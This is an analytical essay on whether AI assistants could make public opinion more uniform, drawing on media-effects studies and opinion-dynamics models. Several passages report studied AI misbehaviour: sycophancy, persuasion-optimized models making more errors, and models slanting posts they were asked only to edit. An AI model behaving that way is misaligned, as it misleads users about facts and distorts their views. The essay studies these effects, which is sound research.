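Network television gave Americans a common source of news, but there is only weak evidence that it made their opinions more alike. Studies of newspapers and cable channels show more clearly that a single outlet can change how its audience votes. Whether this makes public opinion as a whole more uniform depends on who reads or watches.

In *Pro-social media* (2026), the journalist Dylan Matthews argues that some media technologies are "converging" and give people a more shared picture of reality, while others, such as the printing press and social media, are "diverging" and open up more varied and conflicting accounts. His main example of convergence is American television news from the 1950s through the 1990s. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at the dinner hour were showing a newscast from ABC, CBS or NBC, and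 by the mid-1970s 75% were. With only three channels, a network gained little by standing out, so all three relied on official sources and kept to a fairly narrow range of views.

Matthews expects assistants to make people's views more alike because they answer everyone in much the same way until a user gives them some context. For example, after an immigration agent shot and killed a driver in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether the driver had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said she hadn't, which annoyed many conservatives, and Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini give similar answers. His main reason for doubting that views will converge is sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear.

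In an essay republished by Asia Times, the blogger Noah Smith hopes for a "Digital Walter Cronkite", named after the CBS anchorman of the 1960s and 1970s. He argues that Democrats and Republicans mostly talk politics within their own party, whereas an assistant is trained on text by both. He therefore expects its answers to be closer to average national opinion than the views of a user's friends, and any influence it has to pull people toward the middle. Smith draws on the philosopher Dan Williams, who expects assistants to strengthen the influence of experts.

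Smith's inference from training text to moderate answers is doubtful, because the models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared got most of their liberal slant from feedback training, not from text. An assistant with that slant could still make opinions more alike, but it would also shift the average opinion. Assistants also don't always agree on facts. Smith cites an analysis by Renault and colleagues of 1.67 million fact-checking requests on X in 2025. When Grok and Perplexity, an AI search tool, rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and flatly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time.

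### The network era

The 90% figure measures reach among people who had a television on, and many people who saw the same news disagreed about it. In Zaller's analysis of opinion on the Vietnam War, both liberals and conservatives were more likely to support the war in its early years if they followed politics closely. By 1970, attentive liberals and attentive conservatives had moved apart. The same three networks dominated television news in both periods, but political leaders had agreed about the war at first and later split. On this account, network news spread whatever agreement or disagreement existed among leaders. The Democratic and Republican parties also overlapped far more in the 1960s than they do now, which could explain much of the era's moderation even if television had no effect.

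George Gerbner and his colleagues made the most direct case that television made opinions more alike. In surveys from the 1970s and early 1980s, liberals and conservatives who watched little television gave very different answers about race, abortion and homosexuality. The gap was much smaller among heavy viewers, mainly because the liberals among them gave more conservative answers. Heavy viewers were also more likely to call themselves moderates. Gerbner called this convergence "mainstreaming" and attributed it to the similar stories and characters that viewers repeatedly saw, in entertainment as much as in news.

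But people choose how much television they watch. Heavy viewers tended to be older, poorer and less educated, and a retired factory worker who called himself a liberal may never have shared a graduate student's views on abortion. Paul Hirsch reanalyzed the survey data behind the earlier claims by Gerbner's group about fear and mistrust. When he controlled for several characteristics at once, most of the links with viewing disappeared, and people who watched no television were sometimes more fearful than those who watched a lot. He also objected that the group could use the idea of mainstreaming to count almost any pattern among subgroups as support for their theory. The surveys fit the idea that television made people more alike, but they can't rule out that heavy viewers were more alike to begin with.

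Markus Prior's *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) offers another explanation for why politics was less partisan in the network era. Many people who preferred entertainment watched the evening news because nothing else was on, and they learned enough about politics to vote. Once cable gave them an alternative, they stopped watching, while people who liked news watched more of it. Average political knowledge changed little, but the knowledge gap between the two groups grew. Those who stopped watching also became less likely to vote, and because they had weaker party ties than news enthusiasts, the remaining voters were more partisan.

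Elections could therefore become more polarized without anyone changing their mind. The spread of opinion among voters would rise even if the spread among all adults stayed the same. So part of the apparent uniformity of the 1960s came from who was watching and voting.

### Newspapers that changed sides

The best evidence on a newspaper's influence comes from Britain's 1997 election. The Sun, the country's best-selling daily, had stridently supported the Conservatives. On the second day of the official campaign it endorsed Tony Blair, the Labour leader, reportedly on the orders of its owner, Rupert Murdoch. Three smaller papers that had endorsed no party in 1992 also backed Labour.

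Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media*, used a survey that had interviewed the same voters since 1992. It recorded which papers people read before four of them switched position, so readers can't have chosen those papers for their new position. Labour's share of the vote rose from 38.9% to 58.3% among 211 readers of the four papers, and from 32.2% to 43.0% among 1,382 other voters. The rise was 8.6 percentage points larger among the readers. Estimates that adjusted for differences between the groups were as high as 14.0 points. For people who had read one of the four papers in every earlier interview, estimates ranged from 12.7 to 25.7 points.

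In 1996, these readers were 6.6 points more likely than other voters to say they would vote Labour, the same gap as in actual votes in 1992. If they were drifting toward Labour anyway, the drift must have started just as the papers changed sides.

If the readers had followed the same trend as other voters, 49.7% of them would have voted Labour. The actual share was 8.6 points higher, equal to about 17% of the readers who would otherwise not have voted Labour. That gives a weight of 0.17 after roughly six weeks of campaign coverage, which is similar to the weights for chatbots told to persuade and far above the central guess of 0.03 for a single default answer. Ladd and Lenz could not separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the slant of the news around it. But The Sun's coverage focused more on leadership than policy, so it gave readers little detailed argument.

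The switch did not make the British public more uniform. Support for Labour had been 6.6 points higher among readers of the four papers than among other voters, and this gap widened to 15.2 points. Readers also did not agree with each other much more than before, as their split on voting Labour went from 39–61 to 58–42.

### Fox News

Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies carried it in about 20% of American towns. Which towns got it depended largely on when each company made a deal with the channel. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared voting in 9,256 towns, some with Fox and some without. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox. Those towns had not been moving toward the Republicans before the channel existed. The difference implies that Fox persuaded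 between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, depending on how broadly the researchers defined a viewer.

The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, as one would expect if rival sources limit a cue-giver's influence. It was also smaller in Republican congressional districts, where fewer people were left to persuade. Some of the Republican gain came from people who would otherwise not have voted.

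Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the towns the original data counted as lacking Fox in 2000 actually had it. With better data, the same method gives a Republican gain of 0.26 to 0.36 points. They also compared places where Fox had different channel numbers. People watch a channel more when its number is low, and Fox's number varied for reasons that had little to do with local politics. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote among them rose by 0.3 points.

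They then built a model of how people choose channels and how the channels change their views. In the model, removing Fox from cable would have cut the Republican vote share by 0.46 percentage points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect increased as Fox's audience grew and its coverage moved to the right. These estimates depend on many more assumptions than the comparison of channel positions does.

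The model also implies that a slanted channel like Fox would narrow the gap between typical Democrats and Republicans if both watched it equally. In 2008, three extra minutes of Fox a week raised the chance of voting Republican by 1.03 percentage points for a typical Democrat but only 0.45 for a typical Republican. But Republicans watch far more Fox, and viewers who move toward a channel's politics then like it better and watch more. Over ten simulated years, this loop split a population with one broad peak of opinion into separate camps on the left and right.

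When Martin and Yurukoglu removed people's preference for like-minded news from their model, viewers of every leaning saw news from the other side, so fewer ended up at the extremes and opposing camps did not form. The average view also moved to the right, because Fox was further from the center than its rivals and now reached everyone. An AI assistant that most people use, with a slant they don't notice or don't mind, would be in a similar position, so views would become more alike and the average would shift at the same time.

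Even when the simulation included the preference, its index of polarization rose by only about 2.4% in a decade. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate in one place that cable news could explain all of the measured increase in public polarization, and in another that it could explain about two-thirds. The measured increase was so small that its confidence interval included zero.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

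*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's experiment on what happens when committed viewers change channels. They recruited 763 regular Fox viewers, most of them strongly conservative, who watched an average of 14 hours of the channel's prime-time programs a week. They offered to pay a randomly chosen 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and used weekly quizzes to check that they did. The paid group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks in September 2020.

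Beliefs changed on subjects that CNN and Fox covered differently. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that CNN watchers were 6 points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They did not change their party identification, and Lempinen reports that their attitudes on policing, climate change and race hardly changed. They also learned from CNN without coming to trust it, since they came to like Fox less but did not like CNN any more than before.

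Two months later, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox and to their earlier opinions. Broockman and Kalla think regular viewing renews a channel's influence. Daily use of an assistant could renew its influence in the same way.

### Social media feeds

Shared sources also compete with everything else people read, watch and hear. The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram show that a large change in exposure can leave attitudes almost unchanged. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months around the presidential election. For a randomly chosen group, they cut posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups to 36% of what people saw, compared with 54% in the control group. This had no detectable effect on eight attitude measures, including how extreme people's ideology was,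 and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

In a companion experiment, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of posts picked by the algorithm (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but neither their political knowledge nor the polarization of their views changed significantly. Removing reshared posts did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

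These results don't prove that a shared source is harmless. Political posts made up only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw, and the posts that replaced like-minded ones came mostly from neutral sources, not from the other side. Three months is also short compared with the years people had already spent on the platform. And the effect of a default answer could be much smaller than 0.12 standard deviations. The central guess implies a shift of about 0.6 points out of 100, which is only about 0.02 standard deviations if opinions have a standard deviation of 25 or 30 points. Even with more than 23,000 people, the experiment would have missed a shift that small.

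Other experiments have found effects. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterms, and their policy views became somewhat less polarized. When a larger group of researchers repeated the experiment in 2020, they found little or no change. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024) changed how often 1,256 X users saw posts hostile to the other party or to democracy, and within ten days this altered how the users felt about the other party. Their experiment targeted the content most likely to matter, whereas the Facebook experiments changed feeds that were mostly about other things. Feelings about opponents also seem to change more easily than policy opinions. Levy (*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, 2020) offered Facebook users subscriptions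 to liberal or conservative news outlets. Outlets from the other side made people less negative about the opposing party but did not detectably change their political opinions.

### How assistants compare with broadcasting

The table starts from network news in the 1960s and shows whether each feature of assistants should raise or lower a forecast of homogenization.

| Feature | Network news | Assistants | Forecast |
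|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Three networks | A handful of companies, with ChatGPT well ahead | About the same |
| Default message | Similar across networks | Similar on broad policy questions, less so on particular votes | About the same on broad policy, lower on particular votes |
| Reach | Most sets in use at the dinner hour | About one adult in ten for news, more through search summaries | Lower |
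| Rival sources | Few on television | Television, news sites, social media and friends | Lower |
| Exposure | Hard to avoid while watching television | Mostly on request | Lower for the public, higher for undecided people who ask |
| Adaptation | None | Answers move partway toward the user | Lower |
| Interaction | None | Users can ask questions and object | Larger mean shift, unclear for spread |
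| Privacy | Critics saw the same broadcast | Critics can't see most answers | Slightly higher |

Opinions converged in Martin and Yurukoglu's simulation because everyone saw the same Fox News. Adaptation probably matters most because it weakens this mechanism. With an s of 0.3, liberals and conservatives who use the same assistant get noticeably different answers, though the answers differ less than their own opinions do.

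Prior's argument suggests that a medium people have to seek out, such as an AI assistant, will miss the less interested citizens whom network news reached by default. But it may have more influence on undecided people who do seek it out. AI summaries in search results are the most similar to network evening news, because people see them without having chosen an assistant. They also adapt less to each user than a long conversation can, so they may be the most likely way for AI to make opinions more alike.

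Hackenburg's experiments suggest that conversation makes assistants more persuasive, but it also takes each user in a different direction. This may be why the spread of opinion did not fall in *DeliberationBench*. Assistants also answer users in private, so critics can't rebut an answer the way Conservatives could read the Sun's endorsement and respond the next day. No experiment has measured how much this difference matters.

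Concentrated ownership also creates a risk that a forecast based on today's assistants would miss, because an owner could later change their slant. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, a single owner of all three cable news channels could have moved the 2008 vote share by up to 29 points by choosing their slant, compared with 19 points for CNN's owner alone. That is a worst case, since an owner who pushed so hard would lose viewers and money. But the Sun changed sides almost overnight, and a company can change an assistant's default answers in one update. This risk should widen the range of any forecast, especially for average opinion, more than it raises the central estimate.

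## What would small individual effects add up to?

A single default answer would hardly change public opinion, even if everyone read it. If readers gave the answer a weight of 0.03 and the assistant adjusted it partway toward each user's existing view, the spread of opinion would fall by about 2%. Fifty such answers on the same issue could reduce the spread by about a third or by only 3%, depending mainly on how much of each answer's effect fades before the next.

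### One consultation

If a user's opinion is x, the assistant's answer is c + s·x, where s is adaptation and c is the default answer multiplied by (1 − s). A default answer of 60 and an s of 0.3, for instance, give a c of 42. The user then moves a fraction w of the way toward the answer:

new opinion = x + w(c + s·x − x) = [1 − w(1 − s)]·x + w·c

The last term is the same for everyone, so it cancels out of the difference between any two people's views. That difference, the standard deviation and the party gap all shrink to 1 − w(1 − s) times their original size. The table uses w = 0.2, roughly the weight that people give a chatbot told to persuade them.

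| Adaptation (s) | What the assistant does | Spread afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives everyone the same answer | 80% |
| 0.5 | Goes halfway to the user's view | 90% |
| 1 | Repeats the user's view | 100% |
| 1.5 | Goes further than the user | 110% |

Average opinion moves toward the default answer by a fraction w(1 − s) of the distance between them. This fraction, the net pull, also determines how much the spread of opinion falls. If the default answer matches the public average, the spread falls but the mean doesn't move. The mean shifts more when the default answer is further away, but the spread falls by the same proportion whatever the distance.

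The party gap and the spread can shrink by different amounts if the assistant adapts to a user's party instead of her own opinion, as some of the models Fu's team tested did. All Republicans then get one answer and all Democrats another. With w = 0.2 and s = 0.5, differences within each party shrink to 80% of their original size, but the gap between the parties shrinks only to 90%.

### When only some people use it

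If half the public consults an assistant whose answer matches the average view, with w = 0.2 and s = 0, the users' spread falls to 0.8 of its starting value and everyone else's stays at 1. The average of the squares of these two figures is 0.82. The public's total spread is the square root of that, or about 0.91 of its starting value.

If the assistant's answer lies one standard deviation from the public average, users move 0.2 standard deviations toward it and the public average moves 0.1. On a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the public average moves 2.5 points. The total spread is still about 0.91 of the original standard deviation, because the new gap between users and non-users adds very little.

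Only about one adult in ten uses assistants for news or election information. At that level of use, the spread of views would fall by about 2% even with a weight of 0.2. With a weight of 0.03 and an s of 0.3, it would fall by 0.2%, and the average would move by about a twentieth of a point.

Even if Democrats all used one assistant and Republicans another, the party gap would widen only when the two products' answers were further apart than the parties' views. If the parties were 3 points apart, the products 2 points apart and w = 0.2, the gap would fall to 2.8 points.

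### The Financial Times forecast

On March 28, 2026, the Financial Times published a forecast based on similar arithmetic, Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He compared chatbots with tens of thousands of survey responses. The responses came from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He found that every chatbot nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok moved conversations toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them toward the center-left by similar amounts.

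James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist, criticized Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users, gave half of them beliefs taken from the survey, and had them discuss politics with the chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of the starting position plus 20% of the chatbot's response. Rosen-Birch objected that this weight was arbitrary, that a conversation between two language models can't show how a person would react, and that the analysis ignored sycophancy.

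The 80/20 average is the formula above with w = 0.2. It doesn't guarantee convergence, because chatbots that repeated each user's view would have left everyone in place, and chatbots that exaggerated it would have driven people apart. The convergence therefore means that s was below 1 for the chatbots' answers. Burn-Murdoch also says the result held after he accounted for sycophancy, and hardliners moved toward the center even when the chatbots knew their politics. *AI Pandering* reports that chatbots moved toward users' initial views in 60% to 90% of conversations, but a chatbot can do that often without fully matching those views.

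Rosen-Birch is right about the size of the effect, though, because Burn-Murdoch assumed that size. Whenever a chatbot doesn't know what the user thinks, s is close to zero and the formula automatically produces a 20% fall in spread. A user at the end of the scale can also only move toward the middle, so any less extreme reply counts as moderation.

The 20% figure has some basis. Rosen-Birch's description of the study behind it matches Hackenburg's persuasion experiments, which imply a weight of about 0.2. But researchers instructed the models in those experiments to persuade, and LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* notes that they also specially trained some of them to do so. If s is 0.3, a weight of 0.2 reduces spread by 14%, and a more realistic weight of 0.03 reduces it by 2%.

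Burn-Murdoch does not appear to have answered Rosen-Birch publicly, but he discussed his data on Bluesky with the blogger behind *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (From Arse to Elbow, 2026). The blogger concluded that the survey questions exaggerate the differences between the parties' voters, and that the "far left" position in the charts was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the views that chatbots moderated weren't very extreme. The blogger also asks why opinions in the charts still cluster on two sides if chatbots bring people together. The formula can explain this, since shrinking every difference by the same proportion brings two clusters closer without merging them.

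### Repetition and forgetting

Small effects can add up if people keep consulting the same source. With w = 0.02, s = 0 and no forgetting, each consultation leaves 98% of the previous spread in views, so about 36% of the original spread remains after fifty consultations (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36).

But people also drift back. Let each person move 2% of the way toward the assistant at every step and 8% of the way back toward their original view. The two pulls balance when the person has moved a fifth of the distance to the assistant, since 0.02 is a fifth of 0.02 + 0.08. Spread therefore settles at 80% of where it began. It gets halfway there in about seven steps and barely changes after twenty or so. If r is the rate at which people return:

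settled spread = r / [r + w(1 − s)]

The outcome depends on how strong the assistant's pull is relative to everything that opposes it. If r, the strength of that opposition, falls from 0.08 to 0.04, spread settles at 67% instead of 80%, even though the assistant is no more persuasive. If r is zero, even a tiny pull eventually makes everyone agree.

Forgetting and rival cues are both part of r. Friends and newspapers pull someone back to her original view when they keep repeating it. A party's messages instead pull supporters toward the party line, which helps keep the two parties apart but can make people within each party more alike.

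The evidence on forgetting is consistent with very different forecasts. About 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. The table shows where the spread of users' views, measured just after a consultation, would settle if the remaining effect kept fading at the same rate and w were 0.03.

| Consultations on one issue | Spread if everyone hears the same answer (s = 0) | Spread if the assistant adapts (s = 0.3) |
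|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 97% | 98% |
| Once a month | 95% | 97% |
| Once a week | 86% | 90% |
| Every day | 49% | 58% |

The average ChatGPT user probably sends a political message between once a month and once a week, counting all issues, so once a month is already a lot for a single issue.

The 40% of the effect that remained after a month could instead be permanent. Each answer would then have a lasting weight of 0.012, and fifty monthly answers would cut spread to 55% of its starting value with s = 0, or 66% with s = 0.3. A single follow-up at one month can't distinguish a permanent effect from one that keeps fading. Another at six months would help, because about 40% of the effect would remain if it were permanent and less than 1% if it kept fading.

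Conversations also differ by chance, and the effects of these differences can build up with repetition. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each conversation has a net pull of 0.03 and a random push of about 0.7 points, the amount that seemed plausible for *DeliberationBench*. With no forgetting, the spread of opinions after fifty conversations would still be 96% of its original size, because the random pushes add back nearly all the variation that the shared pull removes. But the party gap would have fallen to 22% of its original size, because random pushes average out across thousands of people, so party would predict a person's opinion much less well.

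### When people also influence each other

The simple model leaves out conversations between users. Researchers who study opinion dynamics have several standard ways to include them.

In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and the opinions of the people they listen to. As long as everyone is connected, they generally end up agreeing. If they also give any weight, however small, to an assistant that never changes its answer, they all converge on that answer.

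The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds an attachment to each person's starting opinion:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average of what the person hears

Here λ measures stubbornness from 0 to 1. People usually settle into stable disagreement, much as in the model with forgetting. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, calls the starting opinion innate and the changing one expressed, so this model can also represent people whose public statements differ from their private views.

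*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) compares an assistant to a stubborn person in this model, except that the assistant's position moves as it learns from the user's past. An assistant that remembers what someone thought last year could therefore pull her back toward her old views and slow homogenization.

In the Hegselmann–Krause model, people listen only to others whose opinions are within some distance of their own. If that distance is small, they split into clusters that agree internally and ignore each other.

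Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, added an AI that reports the community's average opinion. He simulated 500 people with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1. When everyone always took the AI into account, they all converged on the middle, even if its answer made up only 1% of each update. When people listened to the AI only if its answer was close to their own view, separate clusters of opinion usually survived. A weak AI sometimes merged these clusters better than a strong one. Rodrigo suggests that a weak pull gives groups time to absorb people with nearby opinions, whereas a strong one leaves outsiders behind.

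The consensus at 1% is less alarming than it sounds because it depends on people having no attachment to their starting opinions. This is the zero-forgetting case again, in which any steady influence eventually determines where opinions end up.

Rodrigo also let some people observe the true answer to a factual question. When only 5% could observe it but everyone listened to the AI, the whole community could learn the answer through the AI, provided people gave the AI enough weight. But when everyone could observe the answer, giving the AI a lot of weight slowed their progress toward the truth, because their views first moved toward the community's mistaken average.

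### AI between people

Assistants can also change what people hear from each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The models still introduced slants. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favorable to feminism and less favorable to atheism. Models from different developers leaned in similar directions.

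Tsirtsis and colleagues then put such editing into the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Readers move toward the slanted posts and write slightly more slanted posts of their own, which the AI edits again. Let m be the share of a writer's opinion that survives editing, with the rest replaced by the AI's own neutral point. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence between people is balanced, the final shift in average opinion is the slant from a single round of editing multiplied by:

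(1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

With a stubbornness of 0.3 and an m of 0.9, the multiplier is 1.9, so an average slant of 2 points eventually moves opinion by 3.8 points. The researchers also simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, assuming that 60% always used Gemma to edit their posts. Less stubborn populations moved further, and on abortion the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial slant.

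This result is mostly about average opinion. If everyone hears the same mixture of posts, editing adds the same amount to what each person hears and leaves the final spread of opinion unchanged. Editing has more effect on the gap between groups that talk only among themselves, because it pulls both groups' conversations toward the same neutral point. With the same values of λ and m, the formula implies that this gap would be 81% as large as it would be without AI.

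The simulation probably overstates the effect because its AI users never post without AI. LinkedIn has also withdrawn the post-improvement feature that inspired part of the study.

A platform can still change the slant for every user by changing one sentence in the assistant's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested Grok with the instructions that X uses for its "Explain this post" button. Grok supported the stance of pro-life posts more often than that of pro-choice posts. The bias was no longer statistically significant when the researchers removed a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives.

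### Simulated groups and real ones

The equations assume that people simply average opinions. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) instead had language models act out 50,000 group discussions of statements such as "Parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children." In each round, a simulated person heard from another group member and, in most versions, an assistant, then rated the statement again on a five-point scale.

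After seven rounds, groups with a neutral assistant differed from groups without one by an average of 0.07 points when their members were varied and 0.12 points when their members were alike. Grisold and Schneider think that similar people push each other toward extremes and that a neutral assistant interrupts this. If that is right, an assistant could narrow the distance between like-minded groups on opposite sides. The largest effects came from assistants that knew the user's profile and were told to agree or disagree. Those told to disagree moved varied groups by 0.21 points.

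The figures ignore direction, so chance differences alone would make them positive. Comparisons between versions are therefore more informative than the sizes of the figures. The figures are also based on average ratings, so they don't show how much people within a group came to agree. And since language models played the people as well as the assistant, the simulation is more useful for suggesting what to test than for predicting what people will do.

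Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) put AI into networks of real people in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*. They asked 1,265 participants to rate true and false political statements around the 2024 US election. Some then saw three other participants' answers, while others saw two answers and a message from a bot that gave accurate information in a style suited to them. People with a bot moved 0.35 points toward the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 for the rest.

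Participants also chose whom to follow in later rounds. Among those with a bot, 70% followed it at least once. They also seemed to follow people with more accurate beliefs, which were on average 1.55 points from the truth, compared with 2.02 for the people followed in the other group. If an assistant changes whom people listen to as well as what they think, its influence could outlast the conversation. Models that keep networks fixed leave this out.

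But the comparison favors the bot. Proma and colleagues excluded the most accurate source each person followed from these averages. This removed the bot itself for people who followed it, but it removed the best human source for people without a bot, which left them with a less accurate set. The bot also adapted its style but not its facts, so its position had an s of about zero. An assistant that adapted its position could lead people on each side toward different sources.

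### When models learn from the people they influence

So far, the assistant's default answer has stayed fixed or followed the current average. In practice, developers retrain their models on newer text and users' reactions, some of which earlier models have influenced. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes a related problem, model collapse, in which models trained increasingly on text from other models grow more alike.

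*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that a feedback loop between users and AI assistants could lead people to agree confidently on something false. Suppose a user tells an assistant that crime is rising. The assistant learns this claim from her and others, then repeats it to everyone. She takes its answer as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects what she said earlier. She becomes more confident, and the assistant learns from that too.

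In their model, the loop runs away if:

number of users × the assistant's trust in each user × each user's trust in the assistant > 1

With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to make people settle on a false answer, because their confidence grows faster than their evidence. Below that threshold, their own observations eventually lead them to the truth.

Having millions of users would make the threshold easy to cross only if the assistant treated each user as a separate witness. If it averaged their opinions instead, the threshold would be crossed only if people trusted the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows. Developers also choose much of the feedback that shapes a model's political slant, so real assistants don't simply return their users' opinions to them.

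The researchers also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 nano. In each round, another copy of the model summarized everyone's beliefs and presented the summary as expert opinion. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, views converged near one extreme. Rodrigo's people had converged on the middle because his AI reported an exact average. A written summary can favor whichever view is more popular or better argued, and repeated rounds magnify that tilt. But the simulated people were told to trust the authority and never encountered new evidence, so agreement was likely from the start.

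The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages across 837,989 WildChat conversations. Among messages about morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time for GPT-4 users but rose for GPT-3.5 users. Variety turned downward on the three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

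Other changes around the same dates could explain the drops, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure of the cause. The measure also tracks which ideas people mention, not what they think of them, so users could all start asking about immigration and still disagree about it as much as before.

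## Would closer agreement be good or bad for the public?

Closer agreement would probably help on factual questions that many people now get wrong, if assistants get them right. It is harder to defend on questions of value, which have no expert answer. Even accurate assistants could do harm over time if people who rely on them stop finding things out for themselves, or if the companies that run them later change the answers.

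### Expert knowledge for everyone

In the 1920s, the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that the modern world had grown too large for citizens to understand from their own experience. He wanted societies to set up "intelligence bureaus", where experts would gather facts and explain them to voters and officials. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, the philosopher Dan Williams argues in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (2026) that AI companies are now doing something similar for profit.

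Social media companies profit from attention, so their algorithms favor posts that provoke people. AI companies compete to sell expert-level help, and Williams expects partisan or false answers to lose them money, damage their reputations and bring lawsuits. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes him calling language models "a technocratising force", meaning they return influence to experts. Hvylya reports that Williams also thinks the models can do better than human experts, because they answer each person's particular questions, never tire of objections and don't talk down to anyone.

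Experiments on conspiracy theories support him. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true. But that accuracy depends on how people use the model, since the models Hackenburg's team optimized for persuasion made far more errors.

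Experts can also be wrong, as Williams accepts. In early 2020, American health officials advised the public against wearing masks, then reversed their advice in April. An assistant that repeated what officials said would have spread this mistake along with their correct advice.

The economist Lionel Page expects AI to weaken experts' authority instead. *Power to the laypeople!* (Page, 2026) opens with Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and answered critics by citing his credentials. Both predictions could come true. Someone who asked an assistant about the drug might move closer to the scientific consensus and become less willing to take Raoult's word for it.

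Williams expects only a modest effect on politics. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in how people get information would.

### Shared facts and political argument

Agreement on facts can make disagreement about policy more productive. If one voter thinks the colleges funded by Measure A are still on probation and another thinks they have recovered, they will struggle to discuss whether renewing the tax is reckless. Once they agree on the colleges' record, they can argue about whether the colleges deserve another chance, or settle on stricter audits.

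The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* makes the case that a handful of AI models are starting to rebuild a shared picture of reality. For example, Grok confirmed to X users that air-conditioning companies mark up refrigerant enormously, and rejected a claim that Keir Starmer and Bill Gates were trying to eliminate livestock by 2030. The article adds that chatbots' mistakes tend to lean toward mainstream opinion rather than fringe theories.

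Closer agreement can make a mainstream mistake harder to correct, because fewer people are left to question it. Americans watched the same network news in the early years of the Vietnam War, but that did not make their judgment sound.

### A jury that copies one source

The mathematical case for independent judgment goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem. Suppose voters choose between a right and a wrong option, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right rises as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

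If all 101 voters copy one assistant, the majority is right as often as the assistant is. An assistant that is right 60% of the time raises the group's error rate from 2% to 40% without making any voter better informed. One that is right 90% of the time makes every voter better informed, but the group's error rate still rises from 2% to 10%.

The damage begins well before everyone copies the assistant. In the table, each voter does so with some probability and otherwise uses their own judgment, which is right 60% of the time.

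| Chance that each voter copies | Majority is right if the assistant is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if the assistant is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% |
| 20% | 74% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 100% | 60% | 90% |

If each voter has a 20% chance of copying the assistant, a wrong answer from it leaves them with only a 48% chance of being right (0.8 × 0.6), so the majority is usually wrong too. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that the chance of copying must stay below d/(1 + d) to guarantee that a very large electorate gets the answer right, where d is the margin by which voters favor the right option over the wrong one on their own. Here d is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the limit is one in six.

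Karge also shows that when the source is no more accurate than the voters, the correlation between any two people's votes is the square of the chance of copying. A 20% chance of copying lowers the majority's accuracy from 98% to 74%, but it produces a correlation of only 0.04, which two neighbors comparing their ballots would hardly notice.

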